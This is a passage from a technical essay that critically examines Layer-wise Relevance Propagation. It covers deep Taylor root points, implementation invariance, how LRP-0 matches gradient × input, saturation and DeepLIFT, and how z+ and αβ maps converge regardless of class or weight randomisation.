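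Two regions can have the same slopes, so the test can pass a root point that lies in the wrong region, and the true figure for the γ rule may be below 38.7%. The test also counts any difference in slope as a failure, however small. Montavon and colleagues needed only that the supposed constant change very little between the input and the root. A root point in the wrong region could still give nearly the right relevance shares if the slopes there were similar. The experiment shows that the expansions are not exact, but it doesn't measure how large the errors are.

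Sixt and Landgraf also considered replacing ReLU with a smooth curve to avoid the bends. The expansion at each layer then adds a higher derivative to the calculation, so a network with n layers needs derivatives up to order n, and nobody knows how such chains of derivatives behave.

### Root points that stay and root points that move

When every root point does lie in the right region, Sixt and Landgraf distinguish two cases, depending on whether the root stays fixed when the input changes slightly.

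Take a network in which h = 2x and the output is 3h, and let r be the root chosen for h. The relevance of h is 3(h − r). To pass this down to x, we need the rate at which it changes with x. If r is constant, that rate is 3 × 2 = 6, which is the gradient of the output, and the relevance of x is 6 times its distance from its own root. The same happens with any number of layers, because constant roots drop out each time we take a rate of change, and the remaining slopes multiply to give the gradient. The final map is the gradient times the difference between input and root, plus any relevance left over at the root. If the root is zero and nothing is left over, the map is gradient × input, which the theory was supposed to improve on.

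Sixt and Landgraf note that using a fixed root for each linear region would be valid and even convenient, because it would require only one search per region.

Now let r change with h at a rate k. The relevance of h then changes with h at the rate 3(1 − k). If k is 0, the rate is 3. If k is 1, the rate is 0, and x gets no relevance. If k is 2, the rate is −3, and a supporting input turns into an opposing one. All three choices of k can have the same root at the actual input, so one couldn't tell them apart by inspecting the root. The theory restricts where a root may be but not how it may move. One can therefore choose the movement to get any relevance, which is why Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory could justify any explanation.

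The loophole is in the justification for the rules, and it doesn't let LRP software produce any map at all. The z+, w² and γ rules do use moving roots, but each rule fixes how they move, so the user can't adjust them for individual inputs. The software also never calculates k, because it treats relevance as activation times a constant. Still, a theory that could have supported any rule gives us no reason to believe the one it was used to support. Anyone defending the z+ rule has to add and justify further conditions, or argue from measurements.

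### One function, two maps

Another objection to LRP, which doesn't depend on Taylor expansions, is that it can give different explanations for two networks that produce the same output for every input. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed that such networks should get the same explanation, a requirement called implementation invariance, in their 2017 paper on Integrated Gradients, a method that adds up the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2017 paper included a counterexample to LRP, in which two networks that differed only in how their ReLUs were arranged computed the same function but got different LRP maps.

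You et al. found the same problem in a newer rule. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, multiply some activations together, whereas the neurons described so far multiply activations only by fixed weights. The newer rule, part of a set of LRP rules for transformers called AttnLRP, gives each factor in such a product half the relevance.

A network can multiply 2, 3 and 4 in different orders to get 24. If it first calculates 2 × 3 and then multiplies by 4, the last step gives 12 units of relevance to the 4 and 12 to the intermediate product, which passes 6 each to the 2 and the 3. If it calculates 3 × 4 first, the 2 gets 12 units and the 3 and the 4 get 6 each.

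| | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| LRP, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Shapley values | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

The leave-one-out score is the change in the output when one input is set to zero. Setting any factor to zero makes the product zero, so the score doesn't depend on where the brackets go. Neither do the Shapley values, if absent inputs are also set to zero. The brackets do affect LRP, and the effect grows with the number of factors. If a network multiplied ten numbers from left to right, the last would get half of all the relevance and the first would get 1/512.

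To test this on real data, You and colleagues used linear attention, a simplified form of the mechanism by which transformers combine information from different positions. It multiplies three matrices, called queries, keys and values, and the result is the same whichever pair is multiplied first. They built two networks with the same weights that differed only in the order of multiplication. Both classified 14-by-14-pixel images of handwritten digits with 85% accuracy.

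The AttnLRP maps from the two networks had a correlation of 0.79. For leave-one-out and Integrated Gradients, the correlation was 1, as it had to be. So the order of multiplication noticeably changed the AttnLRP maps, but they remained fairly similar.

However, invariance to rewriting the network didn't make a method agree with leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of deleting each pixel. Integrated Gradients is invariant, but its correlation with those scores was −0.37, further from agreement than AttnLRP's 0.07 for one network and −0.07 for the other.

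Ordinary transformers apply a softmax between the two multiplications, so nobody can simply move the brackets in them. You and colleagues suspect that standard attention has the same weakness, but their experiment doesn't test it. (They also tested the language model BERT, to compare different rules on one network.)

### Merging layers first

One reply is to rewrite equivalent networks into the same form before explaining them, which researchers call canonisation. They usually apply it to batch normalisation, a step that rescales and shifts a neuron's values to make training easier. The scale and shift stay fixed after training, so researchers can fold them into the previous layer's weights and bias without changing any output.

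This can change the map. Suppose a neuron receives 3 from one input and −1 from another, and a normalisation step then adds 2, for an output of 4. We use a z+ rule that gives positive biases a share of the relevance. If we treat the normalisation as its own layer, it passes 2 of the 4 units down, and the first input gets both. If we fold it into the preceding layer first, the positive contributions are 3 from the input and 2 from the bias, so the input gets 2.4 units.

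You and colleagues report that earlier researchers found such discrepancies with batch normalisation and removed them by merging layers. I think this is a good answer where it applies. The extra layer was there to make training easier, and few people would want the explanation to depend on whether it had been merged. The product of three numbers can be handled similarly. If we treat it as one operation and split the relevance equally among the three inputs, each gets 8, wherever the brackets were.

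But someone has to notice that a structure is redundant and decide what the standard form is. Merging batch normalisation doesn't help with the multiplications and softmax in a transformer, and transformers also use a different kind of normalisation. You et al. suggest treating larger blocks of attention as single units, but leave this for future work.

### Do the brackets count?

Another reply rejects the requirement and holds that a map faithful to the computation should differ when the computation does.

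In some cases this seems right. The network that subtracts 2A + B from 6A + C has parts that the equivalent single neuron lacks. An engineer could switch off the neuron that computes 2A + B and see what changes, or use its value in another calculation. Further training might also change the two networks differently. Someone who wants to know how each network works therefore has good reason to want different descriptions of them.

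In linear attention, an engineer can change the order of the brackets after training without changing any weights, and may do so just because one order is faster for long inputs. It would be strange to say that the network then decides differently. The intermediate product is 6 with one order and 12 with the other, but if that counted as a difference in how the network decides, a software update that affected only speed could change the explanation given to a patient or a loan applicant.

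Even if the order matters, the change in the map should reflect it in some intelligible way. In (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 gets twice the relevance of the 3 because it is one step from the output and the 3 is two steps away. Nothing else about the calculation makes the 4 more important. The doubling comes from the decision to split each product's relevance equally between its two factors, and a different convention would remove it. So the reply holds for differences in what a network has learned, but not for the bracket example.

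### An input that makes no difference

Conservation guarantees one of the properties that theorists ask for, which is that the inputs' shares add up to the output. Sarpong and Commey call this completeness. Whether most of their other conditions hold depends on the rule and the network. One of these conditions is that an input that never affects the output should get no relevance.

Suppose one neuron computes A + D, another computes D, and the output is the first minus the second. For nonnegative inputs, the output equals A, whatever D is. When A and D are both 1, LRP-0 gives 1 unit of relevance to A and none to D. The z+ rule ignores the subtraction, sends all the relevance to the first neuron, and splits it evenly between A and D, so D gets half. Under the γ rule with γ = 1, D gets a third.

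D did take part in the computation before it cancelled out, as a defender could point out, but a user who sees half the relevance on D will think that D supported the output. This is more serious than the bracket problem because the map is misleading about a single network, without comparison to another.

LRP-0 avoids the error here because it equals gradient × input on ReLU networks without biases, and the gradient depends only on the function the network computes. It therefore gives equivalent networks of this kind the same map. The formal arguments again support the rule whose maps developers find too noisy in deep networks. Developers prefer rules that lack some of these guarantees but produce cleaner maps. That preference is defensible only if the cleaner maps are more faithful in some other respect.

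### The baselines hidden in the rules

Every root point is a baseline that the input is compared with. Users of Integrated Gradients have to name their baseline, such as a black or blurred picture, so readers can object to it. LRP users also choose a baseline when they pick a rule, but they usually don't state it.

The baseline also differs from neuron to neuron. The example neuron's z+ root is (0.6, 3, 0.6), where B keeps its value. Suppose a second neuron in the same layer has weights −1, 1 and 0. It also outputs 2, but its z+ root is (1, 1, 1), where B has fallen to 1 and A keeps its value. The relevance map adds up shares from both comparisons, so the map as a whole has no single baseline input. In the higher layers, the roots are patterns of activation that might not correspond to any picture.

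That makes it hard to explain what 0.4 units of relevance on a pixel means. For a Shapley value or an Integrated Gradients map, you can at least state the comparison. Sarpong and Commey want authors to do this routinely, and offer a ten-item checklist of assumptions to report with any attribution. For LRP, a useful report would include the rule for every layer, how biases were handled, and any layers merged first. Other people could then reproduce the map and dispute the choices, though reporting the choices wouldn't make them correct.

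### What would make a choice non-arbitrary

To be reasonable, a choice of rule needs a reason that someone could give before seeing the maps, but it doesn't have to follow from a uniqueness theorem. The best kind of reason would start with a question the person wants to answer. For a single neuron, the root points of the z+ rule and LRP-0 each correspond to a sensible question. A person who asks one of these questions and uses the matching rule has not chosen arbitrarily, at least for that neuron.

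Applying a rule to a whole network needs more justification, because a chain of sensible local comparisons might not add up to a sensible answer about the output. The rule should give the same map when someone rewrites the network in a way that nobody thinks changes how it decides, such as moving brackets or folding in a normalisation step. It should also predict something that can be checked independently, and do so better than other rules. The check should be chosen in advance and run on networks and inputs that weren't used to choose the rule.

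Where no rule meets that standard, we can still check which conclusions hold across rules. All six rules compared earlier give A the largest share of the example neuron's relevance, so the conclusion that A counted most doesn't depend on which of them we use. But whether B counted for or against the output does depend on the rule, so anyone who reports a sign for B should also report the rule.

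## The case that LRP is a variant of the gradient

LRP-0 has better formal support than the other rules, but on ordinary ReLU networks it gives the same map as gradient × input, which standard software can calculate without any propagation rules. Critics infer that LRP is just the gradient described more elaborately. They are right about LRP-0 but only partly about the other rules.

### The gradient and three methods built on it

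The gradient lists a slope for each input, which is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay the same. Machine-learning software calculates gradients constantly because training a network requires them. The software works backward from the output, multiplies the slopes along each path to an input, and adds the products for all the paths to that input.

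How much an input contributes to the output depends on its value as well as its slope. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona et al., 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 and the second for $10,000. Gradient × input gives these amounts because it multiplies each slope by its input.

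In the table, f is the network's output, xᵢ is an input, and x′ is a reference input that the user chooses, such as a black image.

| Method | Score of input i |
|---|---|
| Gradient | ∂f/∂xᵢ |
| Gradient × input | xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ |
| Integrated Gradients | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dt |
| DeepLIFT | (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · mᵢ |

The slope at a single point can be unrepresentative, so Integrated Gradients averages slopes along the line from x′ to x. The scores then add up to the difference between the outputs at the two ends. In practice, the software samples 20 to 300 points on the line, according to Sarpong and Commey.

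DeepLIFT takes less computation. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes it in full. DeepLIFT runs the network once on the reference and once on the actual input. At each activation function, it divides the change in the function's output between the two runs by the change in the function's input. It uses these ratios in place of slopes, and multiplies and adds them along the paths to get mᵢ.

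### Why LRP-0 gives the same map as gradient × input

Under LRP-0, the relevance of every neuron equals its activation times the slope of the network's output with respect to that activation. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues proved this for networks of linear layers, ReLU and max-pooling in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016). Kindermans, Müller and colleagues published a proof the same year in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors*.

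1. This is true of the output neuron, whose relevance is its own value. The slope of the output with respect to itself is 1.
2. Suppose it is true of a neuron k that is switched on, so that its relevance is aₖ · sₖ, where aₖ is its activation and sₖ is the slope. LRP-0 gives a neuron j in the layer below the fraction aⱼwⱼₖ / aₖ of this, because the activation of a switched-on ReLU neuron is the sum of its contributions. The aₖ cancels, which leaves aⱼ · wⱼₖ · sₖ.
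3. A neuron that is switched off has no relevance to pass down. The slope through it is also zero, so it adds nothing to either calculation.
4. Neuron j therefore receives aⱼ times the sum of wⱼₖ · sₖ over all the switched-on neurons it feeds. By the chain rule, that sum is the slope of the output with respect to aⱼ. The claim is now true of j, and the same step can be repeated down to the inputs.

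Max-pooling keeps only the largest activation in a group of neurons. LRP sends all the relevance to the neuron with that activation, and the gradient of the pooling output is 1 for that neuron and 0 for the others, so the two methods agree here too.

The network that subtracts 2A + B from 6A + C shows the cancellation in numbers. With A = 1, B = 3 and C = 1, its hidden neurons are 7 and 5, and LRP-0 gives them 7 and −5 units of relevance. The 7 splits into 6 for A and 1 for C, and the −5 splits into −2 for A and −3 for B. The totals are 4, −3 and 1. To get the same numbers from the gradient, take the slopes 4, −1 and 1 and multiply by the inputs. (Sixt and Landgraf later extended the result to other root points that stay constant when the input changes slightly.)

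Kindermans and colleagues do not present the match between LRP-0 and gradient × input as a criticism. They point out that a ReLU network acts as a linear function for any particular input, and that gradient × input lists the terms of that function. LRP-0 is therefore a valid decomposition of what the network computed. This is a fair defence of LRP-0, but it applies equally well to gradient × input.

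They also warn that a valid decomposition can mislead when the data contain noise. Suppose one sensor records a signal of 2 plus a background hum of 3, a second records only the hum, and the network subtracts the second reading from the first. LRP-0 gives the sensors relevance scores of 5 and −3. These scores correctly describe the subtraction, but someone could easily conclude that the second sensor carried evidence against the signal, when it only helped to remove the hum.

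In a small experiment with handwritten digits, Kindermans and colleagues found that LRP-0 maps were crisp on clean images and got worse with added noise, while the plain gradient stayed fairly stable. Part of the crispness came from multiplying by the input. Blank pixels had the value 0, so they got no relevance, whatever the network did with them. LRP-0 therefore could not mark the gap at the top of a handwritten 4, though the plain gradient did. That gap matters because closing it would make the digit look like a 9.

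### Where the bias goes

The proof requires each neuron's bias to be part of the denominator. For example, a neuron with one input of 2, a weight of 3 and a bias of 2 outputs 8. Gradient × input assigns the input a relevance of 3 × 2 = 6. With the bias in the denominator, LRP-0 also assigns it 8 × 6/8 = 6, and the bias absorbs the other 2. If the bias is left out, LRP-0 assigns the input 8 × 6/6 = 8, which conserves relevance but no longer matches gradient × input. In a network with biases, users generally have to give up either the match or exact conservation over the inputs. Sarpong and Commey state the equality only for networks without biases, a stricter condition than the 2016 proofs need.

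Each option has problems. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a neuron with a bias of −10 and a single input, which we can give a weight of 1. At an input of 9.9, the neuron is off and the input gets nothing. At 10.1, the output is only 0.1, but gradient × input gives the input 10.1 and the bias −10. Leaving the bias out of the denominator gives the input 0.1, which seems more sensible. But this method can also produce large shares from a small output. If a neuron has contributions of 3 and −2.9 and a bias of 1, its output is 1.1 but its contributions sum to only 0.1. Leaving out the bias therefore multiplies each contribution by 11, giving shares of 33 and −31.9. Gradient × input does not divide, so it gives 3 and −2.9.

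### How the other rules change the slopes

Ancona and colleagues extended the proof to other activation functions. They showed that LRP-ε, with a negligible ε, is gradient × input with one change to the chain rule. For an activation function f with summed input z, LRP-ε uses the ratio f(z)/z instead of the slope f′(z). For ReLU, both are 1 when the neuron is on and 0 when it is off.

For tanh, an S-shaped function that passes through zero, the slope and the ratio of output to input differ. At z = 2 the slope is about 0.07, because the curve has almost flattened out, while the ratio is 0.48. The ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, so here LRP-ε behaves a little like Integrated Gradients and may improve on the gradient.

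The sigmoid function causes trouble because its value at zero is 0.5. At z = 0.01 its slope is 0.25, but the ratio of its output to its input is about 50, and at z = −0.01 the ratio is about −50. The map can then depend mostly on a few neurons whose sums are near zero. *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) repeats this warning and groups tanh with the sigmoid, but tanh doesn't have this problem because its ratio tends to 1 near zero. GELU and SiLU, two smooth relatives of ReLU common in language models, don't have it either. Both are zero at zero, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out.

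The remaining rules fit the same scheme if the software also alters the weights. Under the z+ rule, the example neuron's negative weight becomes 0. Its positive weights shrink to two fifths of their size, because its output is 2 and its positive contributions add up to 5.

| Rule | Slopes used for A, B, C | Relevance of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 4, −1, 1 | 4, −3, 1 |
| LRP-ε, with ε = 0.5 | 3.2, −0.8, 0.8 | 3.2, −2.4, 0.8 |
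| γ, with γ = 1 | 2.29, −0.29, 0.57 | 2.29, −0.86, 0.57 |
| αβ, with α = 2, β = 1 | 3.2, −0.67, 0.8 | 3.2, −2, 0.8 |
| z+ | 1.6, 0, 0.4 | 1.6, 0, 0.4 |

Only LRP-0 uses the neuron's real slopes. If B rises by 0.1, the output falls by 0.1, which matches LRP-0's slope of −1 but not the z+ rule's slope of 0.

How close LRP-ε is to the gradient depends on the size of ε. It multiplies a neuron's slopes by z/(z + ε), which is nearly 1 for a strongly active neuron and nearly 0 for a barely active one. Any reduction in noise comes from this departure from the gradient.

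Current LRP software often computes relevance from a modified gradient. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026), for example, runs LRP-ε as a single backward pass with altered slopes, then multiplies the result by the input. In 2017, Shrikumar and colleagues tested gradient × input in place of LRP because they knew of no version of LRP for graphics processors.

Software can run any rule that assigns no relevance to inactive neurons as an altered backward pass, however strange the rule's other choices, by dividing each share of relevance by the activation and treating the result as a slope. This does not show that every such rule is really the gradient. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) make a more useful distinction in *When Explanations Lie*. They class LRP-0 as a gradient-based method, and the z+ and αβ rules as modifications that need their own analysis.

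### Differences that remain

Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, identify one substantial difference between the αβ rule and the gradient. Doubling all the weights into a neuron without a bias doubles its slopes but doesn't change the fractions in which the αβ rule divides relevance, because the factor of 2 cancels. They use this to derive limits on how large the values in a map can get. If the backward pass starts with 1 unit of relevance in a five-layer network, their formula gives a spread of at most 1 between the highest and lowest possible values for the z+ rule, whatever the weights. Comparable limits for the gradient and LRP-ε depend on the size of the weights.

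A smaller spread means that people who average maps over many altered copies of a picture need fewer copies for a reliable average. But the guarantee weakens quickly when negative contributions count. With α = 2 and β = 1, the limit for the same five layers is 768, which is too loose to be much use. Even a stable map may still misrepresent how the network decides.

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026), by a team including researchers at Fraunhofer HHI, notes that the unified account by Ancona and colleagues leaves out the αβ rule. The paper derives the gradient and the αβ rule from two games. In each, two players trace random routes from the output back to the inputs, and a negative weight passes the turn to the other player. An input's score is a weighted count of the routes that reach it on one player's turn, minus the same count for the other player's turn. In the first game, the chance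 of following a connection depends on its weight, and the scores are the gradient. In the second, the chance depends on the connection's contribution (weight times activation), and the scores, multiplied by the output, are the αβ map.

Deep Taylor decomposition could derive the αβ rule only in the special case of the z+ rule, and the second game also covers the other cases. But the choice of rule is still just as free, because the game works for any α and β that satisfy α − β = 1. Someone also still has to explain why a map should follow contributions instead of weights.

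### An input that matters but gets nothing

The gradient has a well-known weakness that most LRP rules share. Consider this function, simplified from an example by Shrikumar and colleagues:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

As x goes from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, and then it stays at 1. At x = 2, setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0, so by this test x is responsible for the entire output. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so gradient × input assigns x a relevance of zero.

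LRP-0 also gives x no relevance. The hidden neuron ReLU(1 − x) is off at x = 2, so it contributes nothing to the output, and the output's bias of 1 absorbs all the relevance. The z+, αβ and γ rules give the same result because they also share out relevance in proportion to contribution. Leaving the bias out of the denominator doesn't help, since the rule then divides zero by zero. These rules miss the effect of x because x matters by switching a neuron off, and they can only send relevance through neurons that are on.

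DeepLIFT solves the problem with its reference point. Take x = 0 as the reference.

1. As x goes from 0 to 2, the sum inside the ReLU falls from 1 to −1, a change of −2.
2. The hidden neuron falls from 1 to 0, a change of −1. The ratio at the ReLU is therefore −1 / −2 = 1/2.
3. The connections on either side of the ReLU each have a weight of −1, so m = (−1) × 1/2 × (−1) = 1/2.
4. Multiplying by the change in x gives 2 × 1/2 = 1, the whole output.

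Integrated Gradients also gives x the full unit, because the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half.

In the original example, the output is 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂), and both inputs are 1. Removing either input alone does not change the output, because the other is enough to keep the hidden neuron off. The leave-one-out score is therefore 0 for both inputs, as is gradient × input. DeepLIFT gives each input 0.5.

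The repair depends on the reference. If the reference for the one-input function were x = 1, the output would be the same there as at x = 2, and DeepLIFT would give x a score of zero. That score could be right for a user who wants to compare x = 2 with x = 1, but the rules that divide by contribution give x zero whatever the user wants to compare it with.

DeepLIFT can still divide credit oddly. If a network outputs the smaller of its two inputs, and those inputs are 5 and 3, the version described here gives all 3 units of credit to the smaller input and none to the larger, although the output would be 0 if either input were 0. Shapley values, with absent inputs set to zero, would give 1.5 to each. Shrikumar and colleagues added a second version, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative contributions separately to handle such cases.

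The 2016 paper has a more realistic illustration, in which Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect DNA sequences that contained both GATA and CAGATG, two short patterns. In the example they show, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA. LRP-0 would have missed GATA too, because the network used a variant of ReLU for which the equivalence proof still holds. One example chosen by DeepLIFT's inventors doesn't show how often this happens.

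This kind of saturation requires biases. Without them, a ReLU network's slopes stay the same all the way from the input to zero. Gradient × input, LRP-0, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT then all give the same map if the reference is zero.

### The comparison of 2017

Ancona and colleagues also compared the methods experimentally, with a test they called sensitivity-n. The test sets n inputs to zero and records how much the output falls. Good scores for those inputs should add up to the fall. For each example and each n, they tried 100 random selections of inputs and calculated the correlation between the summed scores and the change in output. They then averaged the correlations over about a thousand examples, with n ranging from 1 to about 80% of the inputs.

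No method can pass exactly for every n unless the model is linear. If a model multiplies two inputs that are both 1, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so each should score 1. Removing both also lowers the output by 1, so the two scores should add up to 1, but they add up to 2.

They tested networks for handwritten digits with four different activation functions, a small classifier of colour photographs, the larger image classifier Inception V3, and two networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative. LRP-ε matched gradient × input wherever the network used only ReLU, as the proof requires. It failed with sigmoid and softplus (a smooth version of ReLU), which are both nonzero at zero. Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT nearly always agreed, except on a review network that multiplied activations together. Removing inputs one at a time was best at finding the few most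 important ones, but its advantage faded as n grew. On Inception V3, none of the gradient-based methods predicted well whether an input raised or lowered the output.

One film-review network was so shallow that it behaved almost linearly, and all the methods agreed on it and scored close to the maximum. Comparisons on very simple models can therefore make the choice of method look unimportant.

The results for the digit networks have a limitation. Pixel values ran from −1 for the background to 1 for ink, so setting a pixel to zero made it grey instead of blank. A method could score well by predicting how the network reacted to grey spots, which appeared in the training images only at the edges of strokes, if at all.

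More importantly, the only LRP rule the comparison covered was LRP-ε. Ancona and colleagues left out deep Taylor decomposition because it assumes that the input contains no evidence against the output, and their results suggested that such evidence exists. That objection to the z+ rule is reasonable, but the experiment therefore didn't test the rules LRP's developers recommend for lower layers. Later work has compared more of them. The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports less faithful maps when γ is too low, and a lower γ brings the γ rule closer to LRP-0.

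### What LRP adds to the gradient

People still describe the two methods as doing different things. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* says that gradient × input passes local sensitivities backward, while LRP redistributes the prediction itself, and on that basis recommends LRP for checking which variables a model relies on. But for LRP-0 on a ReLU network, with biases in the denominator, both methods produce the same numbers, so this distinction can't be a reason to prefer one to the other. Someone who wants the LRP-0 map might as well calculate gradient × input, which has no denominators to stabilise.

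The argument doesn't extend to the z+, αβ and γ rules, or to LRP-ε with a large ε. These rules differ from the gradient because they replace the network's real slopes with others. Their defenders therefore can't rely on the proofs about LRP-0, and have to show that the replacement slopes make the map more faithful. The composites that Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested on VGG-16 used the αβ rule in the 13 convolutional layers, so most of what needs defending is in those layers.

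## Do the maps depend on the whole network and on the answer being explained?

We can test the rules that depart from the gradient by checking whether their maps still depend on what the network learned. Scrambling the weights ruins a network's answers, so a faithful map should change when we do it. It should also change when we explain the score for "dog" instead of "cat". Under some LRP rules, the map changes little in either case.

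### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, introduced the parameter randomisation test:

1. Compute a map for a picture with the trained network.
2. Replace the weights of the top layer with random numbers, and compute the map again.
3. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights are left.
4. Measure how similar each new map is to the original.

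They also randomised single layers while leaving the others as trained. Their measures included rank correlation, which compares the order in which two maps rank the pixels, and the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch and equals 1 if they are identical.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, to show why looking at maps isn't enough. The edge detector involves no neural network, yet its output looked strikingly like some methods' maps for a trained image classifier.

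The plain gradient passed the test. Guided backpropagation, which changes the gradient calculation by setting negative values to zero at every ReLU on the way back, failed because its maps hardly changed. (Sixt and colleagues later found a bug in the code that had frozen these maps even when the early layers were random. They confirmed that randomising only the last layer left the maps the same.)

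Gradient × input, which equals LRP-0 on ReLU networks, had a mixed result. Adebayo and colleagues could still make out a bird in its maps after randomising several blocks of layers, because the method multiplies the gradient by the picture. The rank correlation with the original map stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but when they kept the signs it dropped to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. So these maps do depend on the top layers, but someone looking at a heatmap could easily miss the change.

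The last layer matters especially because the "cat" and "dog" neurons receive the same activations from the layer below and differ only in their weights and biases. If we swapped these, the "cat" neuron would compute the dog score. So if a map's pattern doesn't depend on the last layer's weights, it must be the same for every class. Such a map may show what the network detected in the picture, but not why the network answered "cat".

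### How the starting class fades

Adebayo and colleagues did not test the z+ rule. Sixt and colleagues did, and found a mathematical reason for it to fail.

One backward step of LRP multiplies a layer's list of relevance values by a matrix of shares. Suppose a layer and the one below it have two neurons each. The first upper neuron passes 0.7 of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 0.3 to the second. The second upper neuron passes down 0.4 and 0.6. The matrix has the rows (0.7, 0.4) and (0.3, 0.6). The table shows how 1 unit of relevance passes through four such layers, starting from either "cat" or "dog".

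| Layers passed | Starting from "cat" | Starting from "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |
| 4 | (0.575, 0.425) | (0.567, 0.433) |

Each layer shrinks the difference to 30% of its previous size, because the shares in the top row differ by 0.3. Both columns approach (0.571, 0.429). Conservation doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only each map's total. If the cat score is 10 and the dog score is 5, the maps add up to 10 and 5, but they divide those totals in nearly the same proportions. Software usually rescales heatmaps for display, which hides the difference in totals.

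A matrix has rank one if it turns every starting list into a multiple of the same list. Sixt and colleagues proved that the product of an infinite sequence of matrices without negative entries converges to rank one if the matrices approach a limit that has no column of zeros and no two columns at right angles. Two columns are at right angles if the corresponding upper neurons pass relevance to separate sets of lower neurons. Intuitively, each step averages the previous layer's possible patterns, and an average always lies between the things averaged, so the range of possible patterns narrows until only one is left.

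Real networks have a limited number of layers, so the speed of convergence matters. In a simulation with random non-negative matrices sized like the layers of VGG-16, the columns became identical to within rounding error after seven multiplications. Convolutional layers converge more slowly across an image because neurons that cover distant parts of it share no inputs.

The theorem doesn't apply to LRP-0, because its shares can be negative or larger than 1. With rows (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5), for example, the difference between "cat" and "dog" would double at every layer. But small accidental differences would double too, which may be partly why LRP-0 maps are noisy.

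A few negative shares don't always stop the products from converging. In further simulations, Sixt and colleagues multiplied the negative weights by a factor β, as in the αβ rule, and the products still converged for β below 4. This is plausible for wide layers, where each neuron has hundreds of inputs and the small negative shares tend to average out.

### Trained networks

Sixt and colleagues then tested VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on 200 ImageNet pictures. ResNet-50 is a 50-layer network with skip connections, which carry values past some of its layers unchanged.

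They first made two maps for the same picture, one explaining the correct class and one explaining a randomly chosen class. For the z+ rule and the other methods that converge, the SSIM between the two maps was very close to 1. For the remaining methods it was between 0.4 and 0.8. In one example with VGG-16, the z+ maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

Randomising the weights from the top down separated the methods into the same two groups. The maps of the converging methods stayed similar even when convolutional layers were random. Randomising the last layer sometimes reversed the sign of a whole map, so Sixt and colleagues also compared the original map with the inverted one and took the higher similarity. This seems fair, since a reversed sign everywhere gives no information about which pixels mattered.

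They also measured the convergence directly. They replaced the relevance at an upper layer with random numbers, propagated these down the network, and repeated this with other random numbers. They compared the results by cosine similarity, which is 1 if two results have the same proportions. The median similarity reached at least 0.99 for all the modified methods except LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, which compares two runs of the network. The αβ rule with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16, but its maps were noisier, and it still converged considerably on ResNet-50. The more common setting of α = 2 and β = 1 converged. Even in a six-layer network, the median for the z+ rule was above 0.999999.

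DeepLIFT provided a good test of the explanation. It calculates positive and negative contributions separately but lets them influence each other as it passes them back through the network. Sixt and colleagues predicted that DeepLIFT would converge if they removed this interaction, and it did. This makes it much more likely that the problem arises because positive and negative relevance don't interact, and that the maps aren't similar just by coincidence in the pictures.

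Users could easily overlook the problem because most pictures in the standard collections show one kind of object. If a picture contains only a cat, a map that always marks the most prominent object looks right for "cat", and few people ask for the "dog" map. Sixt and colleagues accept that the problem may not matter for some uses, such as brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease, where local features may be enough to predict the illness and there is little conflicting evidence to separate.

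### Composites and subtraction

Composites that use LRP-0 in the upper layers don't start to converge until the backward pass reaches the αβ layers. When Sixt and colleagues randomised the weights of VGG-16, the composite maps changed mostly in how strongly each region stood out, while the pattern within a region stayed much the same.

This fits the dog-and-cat photograph from Kohlbrenner and colleagues, in which composite maps separated the two animals. The upper layers can send relevance to the dog's part of the picture or the cat's. The lower layers then distribute it within that part in nearly the same way, whichever class is being explained. So a composite map can plausibly show that "dog" depends on the left half of a picture, but is much less able to show whether the network used the ears or the fur.

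The composite helps less with ResNet-50. This network has a single fully connected layer at the top, so LRP-0 applies to very little of it. Its last convolutional layers work on a grid of only 7 by 7 positions, so a few of these layers are enough to mix relevance from most of the picture. Sixt and colleagues found that the composite did not prevent convergence across the whole picture in ResNet-50.

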